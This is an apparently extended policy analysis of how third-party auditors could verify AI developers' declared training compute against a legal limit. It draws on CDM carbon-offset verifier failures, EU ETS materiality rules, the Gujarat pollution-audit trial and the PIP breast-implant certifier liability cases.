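Neither the buyer nor the seller had a reason to object if these forecasts were too pessimistic. The seller got more credits to sell, and the buyer could meet its target more cheaply, because a worthless credit counted as much as a genuine one. By contrast, a gas plant's supplier loses money if the plant understates the gas it received. Until the end of 2020, EU companies could also use many CDM credits in place of ETS allowances, so each worthless credit used this way let a European plant emit another tonne.

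Even an accurate measurement could support a false claim. Some chemical factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas that traps thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. In 2011 Lambert Schneider found that some of them produced more of the gas when they could earn these credits. Verifiers could correctly measure how much gas a factory had destroyed but not know how much it would have produced without the credits.

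### Suspensions between 2008 and 2010

The CDM's Executive Board suspended several of its best-known verifiers within about 16 months. The first was DNV, a Norwegian firm that had assessed close to half of all registered projects. A spot check in November 2008 found five breaches of procedure, according to Energy Risk's *UN suspends carbon credit verifier DNV*. International Rivers, a group that campaigned against many CDM dam projects, reports in *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended* that the board cited staff without the required expertise, a lack of internal audits and undocumented decisions.

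The board reinstated DNV in February 2009. SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009) reported that during the suspension the firm had continued its existing work but couldn't submit projects for registration or request credits. The board suspended the British arm of SGS in September 2009 and later reinstated it too. Press reports at the time said SGS couldn't show that its staff were qualified or had examined projects properly.

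In March 2010 the CDM Executive Board suspended the German firm TÜV SÜD and partly suspended the Korea Energy Management Corporation. TÜV SÜD had approved projects despite its own doubts about whether they were additional, according to International Rivers' *Outcomes of CDM Executive Board Meeting*. The board also questioned the qualifications of some of the firm's staff. Its *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* records that the board gave the firm a hearing and an appeal before suspending it.

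These suspensions show that a supervisor can punish large verifiers, but the firms lost little of their market position. Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* quotes an analyst who expected no immediate effect on credit prices, because other firms' projects were already waiting in the UN's backlog. A suspension would be more disruptive for an authority with only three accredited auditors for training runs. The UN's accreditation staff also had to deal with disruption from suspensions, and the CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* includes a proposal to protect projects whose verifier was suspended partway through the work.

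The problems continued after the suspensions. Carbon Market Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension* (July 2010) published ratings of the main verifiers that ranged from D to F. The campaign group said the board usually held up a project because it disagreed with the verifier about additionality. The ratings therefore measured how often verifiers met the board's expectations, and the board could also have been wrong. The CDM Executive Board later partly suspended another verifier, JACO, according to its *Modalities of the Suspension*.

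The board found most of these faults by checking files, staff records and procedures, and didn't have to prove that a particular wind farm would have gone ahead without credits. Better files and better-qualified staff could make the verifiers' judgments more careful, but those judgments would still depend on forecasts rather than measurements.

### How many projects would have happened anyway

Later studies suggest that the verifiers approved many projects that weren't additional. Martin Cames and colleagues assessed the main types of CDM project for the European Commission in 2016. They concluded that 85% of the projects they covered were unlikely to have produced savings that were both additional and not overstated. Only 2% were highly likely to have done so. These figures depend on the researchers' judgments about whole types of project, such as whether wind farms in general needed the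 income from credits.

Raphael Calel and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2021. They looked for Indian wind farms that received credits even though they appeared more profitable than wind farms built without credits. Investors would very probably have built these farms anyway, and the researchers estimated that at least 52% of the approved credits went to them. The method relies on estimates of profitability. The figure is a minimum because the method can't identify unprofitable projects that would have gone ahead for other reasons.

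The two carbon schemes accredited verifiers in similar ways, and some of the same firms worked in both. More importantly, though, ETS verifiers certified only what a plant had emitted, while CDM verifiers also had to certify what would have happened without the offset project, which nobody could observe.

A training run declaration is closer to an ETS report than to an offset claim, because it covers compute and data the developer has used. An authority could lose this advantage by adding conditions that depend on counterfactuals. If it let a developer exceed its limit in return for cancelling another large run, an auditor would have to certify that the developer would otherwise have carried out that run, and the developer could invent ambitious plans in order to cancel them. The claim that drug research needs a model of a certain size is also counterfactual, since it depends on what a smaller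 model could have done. The authority should judge that claim when it grants the exemption, instead of asking the auditor to certify it afterward.

### Materiality near a compute limit

In the earlier example, the declared total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the limit is 10^26. An auditor applying the ETS's 5% materiality level would look for errors larger than 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. An undercount of that size would still leave the true total under the limit, so 5% looks suitable.

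A 5% tolerance would not suit a developer that declared 9.6 × 10^25, because a 5% undercount would put the true total at about 1.01 × 10^26. This is less of a problem in the ETS, where a plant pays for every tonne, so a 1% error costs about the same whether the plant emits 561,000 tonnes or 571,000. With a compute limit, a small error can decide whether the developer stayed within its exemption.

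The largest undercount that still leaves the developer within its limit, as a share of the declared figure, is:

(limit − declared compute) ÷ declared compute

This is 11% for a declaration of 9 × 10^25, 4% for 9.6 × 10^25 and 1% for 9.9 × 10^25. An authority could set materiality at 5% or this percentage, whichever is lower. The ETS regulation already uses the same idea, since a misstatement is also material if it could change how the authority treats the report.

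Measurement is the harder problem. An auditor can't usefully apply a 5% rule if it has only a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate, which can differ twofold even for an honest developer. Suppose one estimate gives the declared 9 × 10^25 and the other gives 1.8 × 10^26. The auditor couldn't call a gap of that size a misstatement, even though the higher figure is 80% over the limit. With twofold uncertainty, the auditor could be sure of compliance only if the declaration were below 5 × 10^25, which would restrict the developer to half the compute the authority had allowed.

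The ETS shows how much more accurate the measurements would have to be. When a plant can't use the standard methods, the regulation caps the uncertainty of its annual total at 7.5%, 5% or 2.5%, depending on its size. The table applies these caps and the matching materiality levels to the declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP, on the assumption that measurement error and misstatement both make the declared figure too low.

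| Basis for the declaration | Measurement uncertainty | Misstatement allowed | Highest true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS rules for the largest plants | 2.5% | 2% | 9.4 × 10^25 |
| ETS rules for medium-sized plants | 5% | 5% | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| ETS rules for small plants | 7.5% | 5% | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| Two estimates that may differ twofold | 100% | None | 1.8 × 10^26 |

The run stays below its limit only in the first two rows. Even there, it could exceed the limit, because the ETS defines uncertainty as a range that contains the true value 95% of the time.

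### A monitoring plan for a training run

A plant can calculate its emissions by multiplying the amount of fuel burned by an emission factor. A developer could calculate compute in a similar way, by multiplying the number of tokens processed by the number of operations per token. Before training started, the authority would approve a plan for measuring both numbers.

| In the power plant's plan | In the developer's plan |
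|---|---|
| The chimneys and fuels that count | The clusters and training stages that count, including post-training and steps repeated after a crash |
| The emission factor | The operations per token, with a rule for attention |
| The gas meter | A counter of tokens or operations, on chips used only for the declared run |
| Calibration of the meter | Test jobs of known size, before the run and at intervals during it |
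| Estimates for missing readings | An assumed speed for any period without logs |
| Approval to burn a new fuel | Approval to add a cluster, a training stage or a new number format |

The auditor could then concentrate on whether the developer had followed the plan.

The comparison is weakest on metering. A gas plant often has a billing meter that belongs to its supplier and is subject to legal control, but the software that counts tokens usually belongs to the developer. The closest equivalent is an electricity meter, since the electricity company has an interest in recording every unit. However, converting electricity into operations requires knowing the chips' utilisation, which the auditor also needs to check. The authority would need either a counter that the developer couldn't alter or a way to test the token count, such as re-running parts of the training.

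Calibration would at least reveal unintentional errors in the counter. The auditor could choose a short training job, calculate the number of operations from the model's design, and compare the result with the counter's reading. It should run some of these tests unannounced, since a developer who knew all the dates could make the counter read correctly only during tests.

The rule for missing logs could matter a great deal. Suppose the run used 20,000 H800 chips for about 130 days, with each chip averaging 400 trillion operations a second. If the developer lost three days of logs and had to count those days at the chips' 16-bit peak speed, its total would rise from 9 × 10^25 to 9.3 × 10^25. Losing ten days would take the total just above 10^26. This might seem harsh after a storage failure, but a milder rule would let a dishonest developer understate its total by deleting the logs of its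 busiest days.

The timing of checks would have to differ from that in the ETS, because a plant that emits more than it expected can buy more allowances the next summer, but a developer that exceeds a compute limit can't undo the training. The plan should therefore require regular readings during the run and set a point at which the developer has to stop. If the approved measurements have an uncertainty of 5%, the developer should stop when the counter reaches about 9.5 × 10^25.

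An authority could also copy the ETS's rule for plants without a valid report. If the developer in this example couldn't get an auditor's opinion, the authority would assume that all 20,000 chips had run at their 16-bit peak for the whole 130 days. That gives 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the limit, and the developer would have to produce better evidence to keep its exemption.

A mistake in an approved plan could make every later figure wrong, even if the developer and auditor both followed the plan correctly. For example, the plan might leave out a small cluster that the developer later uses for post-training. ETS verifiers must report any breach of the monitoring rules they discover, even when the authority has approved the plan. An auditor of training runs would need the same duty, and enough access to the developer's other computing to notice what the plan leaves out.

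## The Gujarat experiment on who pays and picks the auditor

Listed companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and power plants in the EU carbon market choose and pay their verifiers. It's usually hard to tell how much this affects what auditors report, because nobody takes a second measurement. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists working with the pollution regulator took second measurements and ran a randomised trial of a different way to choose and pay auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

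### The old system

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories dumping waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollutants, and send the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulated about 20,000 plants.

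The scheme's rules included several safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and the board barely checked the reports.

Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, though Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000, a price at which the auditor had probably not taken all the measurements.

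### The trial

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
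| Back-checks | Almost none | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, the fee depended on how well the readings matched the back-checks |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places without warning, typically ten days after the auditor. They never audited plants of this class, so they had no clients in the sample to protect. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but in the first year nobody specified a penalty for failing one. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

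Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there didn't know this might happen, so the researchers could see how they behaved when they expected no check.

### What the back-checks found

The legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but in the back-checks, 59% did.

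The auditors' readings were also suspiciously similar, with 73% of their particulate readings falling between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors seem to have made up figures that were legal but not unusually clean. They did this even for some plants whose true readings were very low, presumably because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring one.

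Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reforms cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some distortion remained, as 39% of auditors' particulate readings under the reformed system were just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution violations at plants in the reformed system than at its other plants, so better firms joining the scheme can't alone explain the improvement.

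About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the reformed system. Water pollution fell, but air pollution didn't change significantly. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, describes the effect as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of the 0.21 difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they thought the extreme readings were genuine.

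The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions because they had the most to fear from an honest report, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. If an authority routinely overlooked small breaches of a compute limit, honest audits might also do little to prevent them.

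The reforms also didn't make more plants submit audits. Around 30% of the plants in the sample filed no report each year, with no significant difference between the two systems. Some had closed or argued that the rules didn't apply to them, but others took the risk of not filing, much as an AI developer might leave a training run undeclared.

### Separating the parts of the package

The researchers tested the reforms together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the back-checks.

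They did have reasons to expect the parts to depend on one another. An auditor that is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor can win business by being known as lenient, which counteracts the back-checks. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

Some weaker evidence exists on individual parts of the reform. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution under the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend and the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus worked, but it began for every auditor in the reformed system at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed.

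Evidence from other industries also suggests that it matters who pays. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions and other standards at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also found fewer when the same team had visited before. These correlations may not reflect leniency, because buyers may pay mainly when they already distrust a supplier, and a supplier may have fixed its problems by the second visit. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

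Italian mayors used to appoint the auditors of their own towns' budgets, until a 2011 reform replaced this in stages with random assignment. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) found that towns under the new system improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The effect was larger where the risk of the mayor capturing the auditor had been highest, and where auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits, but the results suggest that random assignment can help without the other changes made in Gujarat, and that it helps more when auditors are competent.

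### The auditor's calculation

An auditor that cares only about money will file a false report if:

gain from the false report > probability of a back-check × penalty

The gain can include the money saved by skipping work, a bribe, and future business from a satisfied client. The formula assumes that a back-check always exposes a false report. If it does so only half the time, the right-hand side is half as large.

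Auditors in Gujarat's reformed system receive a fixed fee, so an auditor who invents readings saves the cost of travel, sampling and laboratory work, which Duflo and colleagues estimate at 26,000 rupees per audit. With a 20% chance of a back-check, the penalty has to exceed 26,000 ÷ 0.2, or 130,000 rupees, almost three times the fee, before taking the measurements is more profitable on average than inventing them.

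If the penalty is exclusion from the scheme, its size depends on how much the auditor would have earned by staying. At a fee of 45,000 rupees and a cost of 40,000, an honest audit makes a profit of 5,000, so an auditor would need 26 audits to make 130,000. That is nearly two years of work for a team limited to 15 plants a year. A higher fee would make exclusion more costly, but only if the authority excludes auditors who fail.

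The accuracy bonus alone wouldn't have been enough. An auditor that dropped from the top half to the bottom quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit, less than the 26,000 it could save by not measuring. Auditors probably also worried that the board would drop them from the scheme or take away their certificates. Some may have preferred to do honest work, which the formula leaves out.

### What Gujarat kept

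The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the reforms also needed the High Court's approval, which came only in 2015. Plants now pay a fixed fee, and software assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can choose who audits a plant.

The board left out the back-checks. As of 2019, its officials were still reviewing the auditors' reports instead of sending anyone to re-measure the pollution, according to 3ie. Officials didn't explain why, but 3ie suggests the cause may have been a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Random assignment removes most of the reward for pleasing a client, but without back-checks an auditor can still save 26,000 rupees by inventing the readings. The 80% fall in false reports was therefore measured under a stricter system than the one Gujarat adopted.

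Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes and changed nothing. Neither state already had outside auditors, as Gujarat did.

The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), now require auditors across India to be assigned to projects at random. But they leave fees to later guidelines, and their list of auditors' duties includes audits assigned by the company behind the project, which seems to conflict with random assignment. The rules don't require back-checks of a random sample, although a government official's report overrides an auditor's if the two disagree.

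*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, proposes that regulators review a random subset of audits and objects that the rules don't require anyone to publish the reports. Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment similarly warns in Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* that audits could become a formality if industries don't disclose their environmental data.

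### Back-checking a training run

Chimney smoke changes from day to day, so a college that measured it ten days after the auditor could honestly get a different result. The Gujarat researchers therefore had to average many readings to judge an auditor. The records of a finished training run don't change, so two auditors who add up chip-hours from the same logs under the same rules should get the same total. Even one large discrepancy would be good evidence of careless or dishonest work.

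But a college could always take another reading at the chimney, whereas a back-checker of a finished training run depends on the developer's records. Hashes would reveal altered records but couldn't restore deleted ones. An authority could require the developer to keep the records until the deadline for back-checks, with a copy stored where the developer can't delete it. It could also treat missing records as a failed check.

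A back-checker who reads the same logs as the auditor can check only the auditor's work, because falsified logs would mislead both. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by taking their own samples. The closest equivalents for a training run are re-running segments and getting electricity readings from the supplier.

### Few developers and few auditors

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. The earlier hypothetical case had only five developers with exemptions and three accredited firms. If an authority drew a firm at random each year, a developer would have a one in three chance of getting the same firm again, compared with about 3% with 34 firms. A firm that expects to audit the same developer again soon has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the developer has no say in the draw.

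A yearly draw would also waste the expertise auditors build up with a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's books take a long time to learn, and a large training cluster is probably at least as hard to learn. Vannutelli's results on expertise also support longer assignments. The drawback is that a longer assignment gives the auditor and client more time to become familiar with each other.

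Random back-checks would also be less useful. If each of the five developers completed one exempted run a year and each run had a 20% chance of a back-check, about a third of years would have no back-checks. It could take a long time to discover that one of the three audit firms was doing bad work. The authority would also be reluctant to ban one of so few firms, so auditors would expect a smaller penalty if they were caught.

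**Pooled fees** from a levy on developers would still work in a market this small. A flat fee would encourage an auditor to cut corners on a complicated run, so the authority should set the fee for each run. It should also allow for extra hours when the auditor finds a problem, as the EU carbon market does.

Instead of drawing an auditor at random, the authority could appoint one with the right skills and no recent business with the developer. But developers might lobby officials for a lenient auditor, a risk that Gujarat's software was designed to remove. With so few firms, the authority could reasonably compromise by ruling out those with conflicts or without the right skills, then drawing at random from any that remain.

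Duplicate audits would do more to change the auditor's incentives. Suppose a firm expects a lenient report to bring it $10 million in later business from the developer. With a 20% chance of a back-check, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter it, which might be more than the firm would lose by leaving the market. If a second auditor checked every run and always caught a false report, any penalty above $10 million would be enough. With only five runs a year, an authority could afford to check them all.

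The second auditor should preferably come from outside the market. If it were another of the three firms, the two would regularly check each other's work, and each might go easy on the other, hoping for the same in return. The authority could instead use a university or national laboratory that sells nothing to developers, much as Gujarat used engineering colleges. More people would see the developer's secrets, but the second auditor could limit this by repeating only some of the tests, chosen after the first auditor had signed its opinion.

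## The PIP breast implant scandal and the certifier's liability

The reformed audits in Gujarat relied on pay and the fear of exclusion to keep auditors honest. The law can give auditors another reason to be careful by letting people sue them for harm that follows a bad audit. French and German courts had to decide how far to allow this after Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone.

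PIP had told its certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, that it used a gel from the supplier Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheaper gel of its own. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant scandal* reports that PIP sold around a million poor-quality implants and that 400,000 women were harmed.

### What TÜV Rheinland agreed to check

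Breast implants sold in the EU need a CE mark, which indicates that they meet EU safety requirements. For high-risk devices, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, usually a private firm that a government has approved to assess such devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

TÜV reviewed the implants' design documents, approved PIP's quality system (its written procedures for designing, making and testing its products), and visited periodically to see whether PIP was following it. An auditor might check that PIP had a procedure for inspecting gel deliveries and kept records of the inspections, but didn't routinely have to cut open an implant and analyse its contents. An auditor of training runs would be in a similar position if it approved a developer's procedure for counting FLOP but never recounted any itself.

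TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation. TÜV also certified the implants' design in 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into the highest-risk class.

### What the announced visits missed

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they knew an audit was coming, and they deleted purchases of its ingredients from the company's computer records.

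However, PIP didn't falsify its records of Nusil purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel, although it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department on visits from November 2004 onwards. They could have discovered the problem by comparing the gel PIP bought with the implants it made, or by asking Nusil how much it had delivered.

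TÜV argued that this comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many raw materials for several kinds of implant and an auditor would have had to allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also said that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other companies' until late 2009. Old stock might explain a few months without purchases, but it is a weak explanation for a year without them in which PIP made as many of these implants as in the previous three years combined.

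A second Cour de cassation judgment, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), upheld findings that auditors had also noticed large, recurring departures from PIP's quality system in sterilisation and complaint handling. The auditors played these down, recommended keeping the certificate, and grew closer to PIP over time.

The French medical devices regulator inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased, and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a court eventually convicted its managers of fraud. Health authorities advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that about 30,000 French women were affected and more than 18,000 had implants removed.

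PIP had no money to compensate the women. Its insurance paid at most €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. Many of the women therefore sued TÜV.

### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that TÜV's contract was only with PIP, that certification served to get devices onto the market rather than to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing.

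Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a certifier, which EU law calls a notified body. In 2017 the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But the notified body did have a "duty to be alert", and had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the legal requirements.

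The court said that certification was meant to protect the people who use the devices, disagreeing with the German appeal court. But its judgment, *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2017), left each country to decide when a careless certifier must compensate patients. The judges added that EU law required certifiers to carry liability insurance, but that this requirement alone gave patients no right to compensation.

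A certifier whose duty begins only when there is evidence of a problem can benefit from not looking for it. An authority could avoid this by listing tests that every auditor of a training run must perform, including comparing the declared compute with the electricity supplied.

### Different outcomes in Germany and France

Later in 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's case because nothing had given TÜV reason to suspect PIP. In 2020 it accepted that a certifier could in principle owe patients compensation, but no claimant in Germany won. The last German claim has now failed, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants*, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also rejected claims.

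In 2013 a French court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €53 million to six distributors and 1,600 women (DW, *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*). An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, so hundreds of women would have to repay their compensation (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018.

In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to find TÜV liable. It concluded that the shortage of gel purchases called for unannounced checks, which would have exposed the fraud. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court awarded each claimant €3,000.

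On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV and its French subsidiary had been careless, but cancelled the order on damages. The appeal court had held them responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The judges sent the case to Lyon for a new decision. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further rulings from 2024 that accept that the certifier could be liable.

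The German and French courts applied the same EU law but differed over whether TÜV had reason to be suspicious. The French courts had the purchasing figures from the criminal investigation and held that auditors who had looked at those records should have seen the gap.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. It maintains that TÜV's job was to check procedures, not products. PIP did deceive TÜV, but a careful auditor might still have found out.

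In early 2023 a French court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Implant Register reports that TÜV was ordered to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British, and that its lawyer recommended an appeal. A lawsuit this slow gives a firm little reason to improve next year's audits, though insurers and competitors may respond sooner.

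### Unannounced audits

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies send at least two auditors on an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every three years. It also recommended that they compare purchases of crucial materials with the number of finished products, the check that would have exposed PIP.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, in addition to yearly surveillance audits. The notified body must keep the timing secret and test samples of the products or from the manufacturing process.

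A five-year interval would be far too long for training runs. An auditor that made one visit at a random time in five years would have about a 7% chance of arriving during a particular four-month run. An authority would need to require at least one surprise check per run.

Surprise inspections are also harder to carry out in a data centre. PIP's employees had to move containers of gel, but a developer could stop an undeclared job while the auditor was still at the security desk. The auditor would need advance clearance and immediate access to live job records, which it could then compare with power readings from the hour before it arrived.

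### Accountants' liability to outsiders

Courts had already spent decades deciding who can sue a careless accountant. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case from 1931, accountants certified the books of a rubber importer that was insolvent. They supplied 32 copies of the certified balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. One lender, Ultramares, then lent the importer money.

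The court refused to let Ultramares recover its losses for ordinary negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a fraud claim, which could succeed if the accountants had certified the books without genuinely believing they were accurate.

Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in an electronics company and then taken it over, relying on accounts that allegedly showed a profit when the company had made a loss. The judges held that the law requires audits so that shareholders as a group can oversee a company, not so that individuals can decide whether to buy its shares. An auditor may owe a duty to an outsider if it knows that the outsider will rely on its opinion for a particular transaction.

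In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), about the failed computer maker Osborne, California's Supreme Court held that in general only the client can sue an auditor for negligence. Outsiders can sue over a negligent misstatement if the auditor intended to influence them in a specific transaction. The court observed that investors can investigate for themselves or pay for their own audit, and it doubted that wider liability would improve audits.

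Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 is much tougher on auditors. If certified accounts in a public offering contain a material misstatement, people who bought the securities can sue the auditor without proving that it was careless or, usually, that they read the accounts. The auditor avoids liability if it proves that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts. Cardozo's worry is less serious here because the law defines who can sue and limits damages by reference to the offering price.

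Germany caps what an auditor owes the audited company for ordinary negligence. After Wirecard collapsed, parliament raised the cap for listed companies from €4 million to €16 million per audit and removed it for gross negligence. Investors generally can't sue an auditor under this rule.

### Arguments about wide liability

An auditor that must pay for the harm it fails to prevent has a reason to do more than the minimum. The people harmed also have a reason to pursue the auditor when a regulator lacks the staff or will to do so. The women with PIP implants kept suing for years after governments had dealt with the fraud.

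The usual objection to holding auditors liable is that their fees are tiny compared with the losses they might have to cover. Careful firms could leave the market, because even a good audit can miss a fraud and a court may judge the audit with hindsight. Laventhol & Horwath, then one of the largest American accounting firms, went bankrupt in 1990 while facing scores of lawsuits, though it also had other financial problems.

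Auditors can also protect themselves by promising less. Many British audit reports contain a paragraph denying responsibility to anyone except the company's shareholders as a body. An auditor of a training run might certify only that the declared total matches the logs the developer supplied, which could be true even if the developer had falsified them all.

Large firms still audit public offerings under Section 11, which suggests that heavy liability is workable if the law defines who can sue and for how much, and exempts auditors that can prove they were careful. An authority could also prescribe the wording of the auditor's opinion so that a firm could not reduce its liability by certifying less.

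### Who could sue over a false training declaration

Suppose the developer in the earlier example was allowed to use 10^26 FLOP, used 1.2 × 10^26 and declared 9 × 10^25, and that its auditor carelessly certified the declaration.

The authority relied on the opinion, so it would have the clearest claim even under *Caparo*. But its only provable loss might be the cost of investigating the breach, which could be less than the audit fee.

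A rival developer that kept to its own limit might have lost customers to the larger model. A court following *Caparo* would probably reject its claim against the auditor, because the auditor gave its opinion to help the authority enforce a limit, not to protect rivals' sales. The rival would also have to show that the customers left because of the extra compute rather than better data or a lower price.

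Someone injured with the model's help would have suffered the kind of harm that courts are more willing to compensate. But they would have to prove that the extra 2 × 10^25 FLOP made a difference. If a model trained within the limit would have given the same help, the false certificate didn't cause the injury. Testing this directly would require training the smaller model.

Most people would have faced a greater risk of injury without being injured. French courts sometimes compensate people for anxiety about a risk, and did so for healthy women with PIP implants. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac report that the Cour de cassation defined this harm in December 2024 as anxiety from exposure to a significant risk of serious illness, and required claimants to prove they had been exposed. In February 2026 the court confirmed that awareness of a high risk is enough, according to Chambers' *Product Liability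 and Safety 2026* (2026).

A woman can prove that she has a PIP implant, but a member of the public could not easily show that a model trained with 20% too much compute had exposed her personally to a high risk. Private lawsuits would therefore be weakest when a developer had broken the limit but no disaster had followed, which is when an authority would most want to deter a second breach.

### When damage exceeds the auditor's assets

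If all 400,000 women received the average award reported by Reuters, the total would be about €6.6 billion. TÜV Rheinland's *TODAY FOR TOMORROW* gives the group's 2025 revenue as about €3 billion and its operating profit as €242 million, so paying that total would take about 27 years of operating profit. Most of the women have not won such awards, but a dangerous AI model could cause far greater losses, and a specialist audit firm might be far smaller than TÜV.

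A firm that can't pay for all the damage also has too little reason to prevent it. An auditor that cares only about money will run an extra test if:

cost of the test < reduction in the chance of a missed breach × damages the auditor would pay

Suppose a test costs $1 million and cuts the chance of missing a breach from 2% to 1%. If the breach would cause $1 billion of damage, the test prevents an average of $10 million in losses and is worth running. But if the auditor has only $50 million to lose, the test saves it an average of $500,000, so it will skip the test. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A legal cap on damages has the same effect.

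### Penalties, insurance and personal sign-off

An authority has other ways to hold auditors responsible:

| Measure | What triggers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | Proof that carelessness caused a loss | Few people could prove a loss from a breached limit |
| Fixed penalty | A skipped test or a careless false opinion | A firm may treat a small penalty as a business cost |
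| Loss of accreditation | A serious breach of the auditor's duties | The authority may have no replacement |
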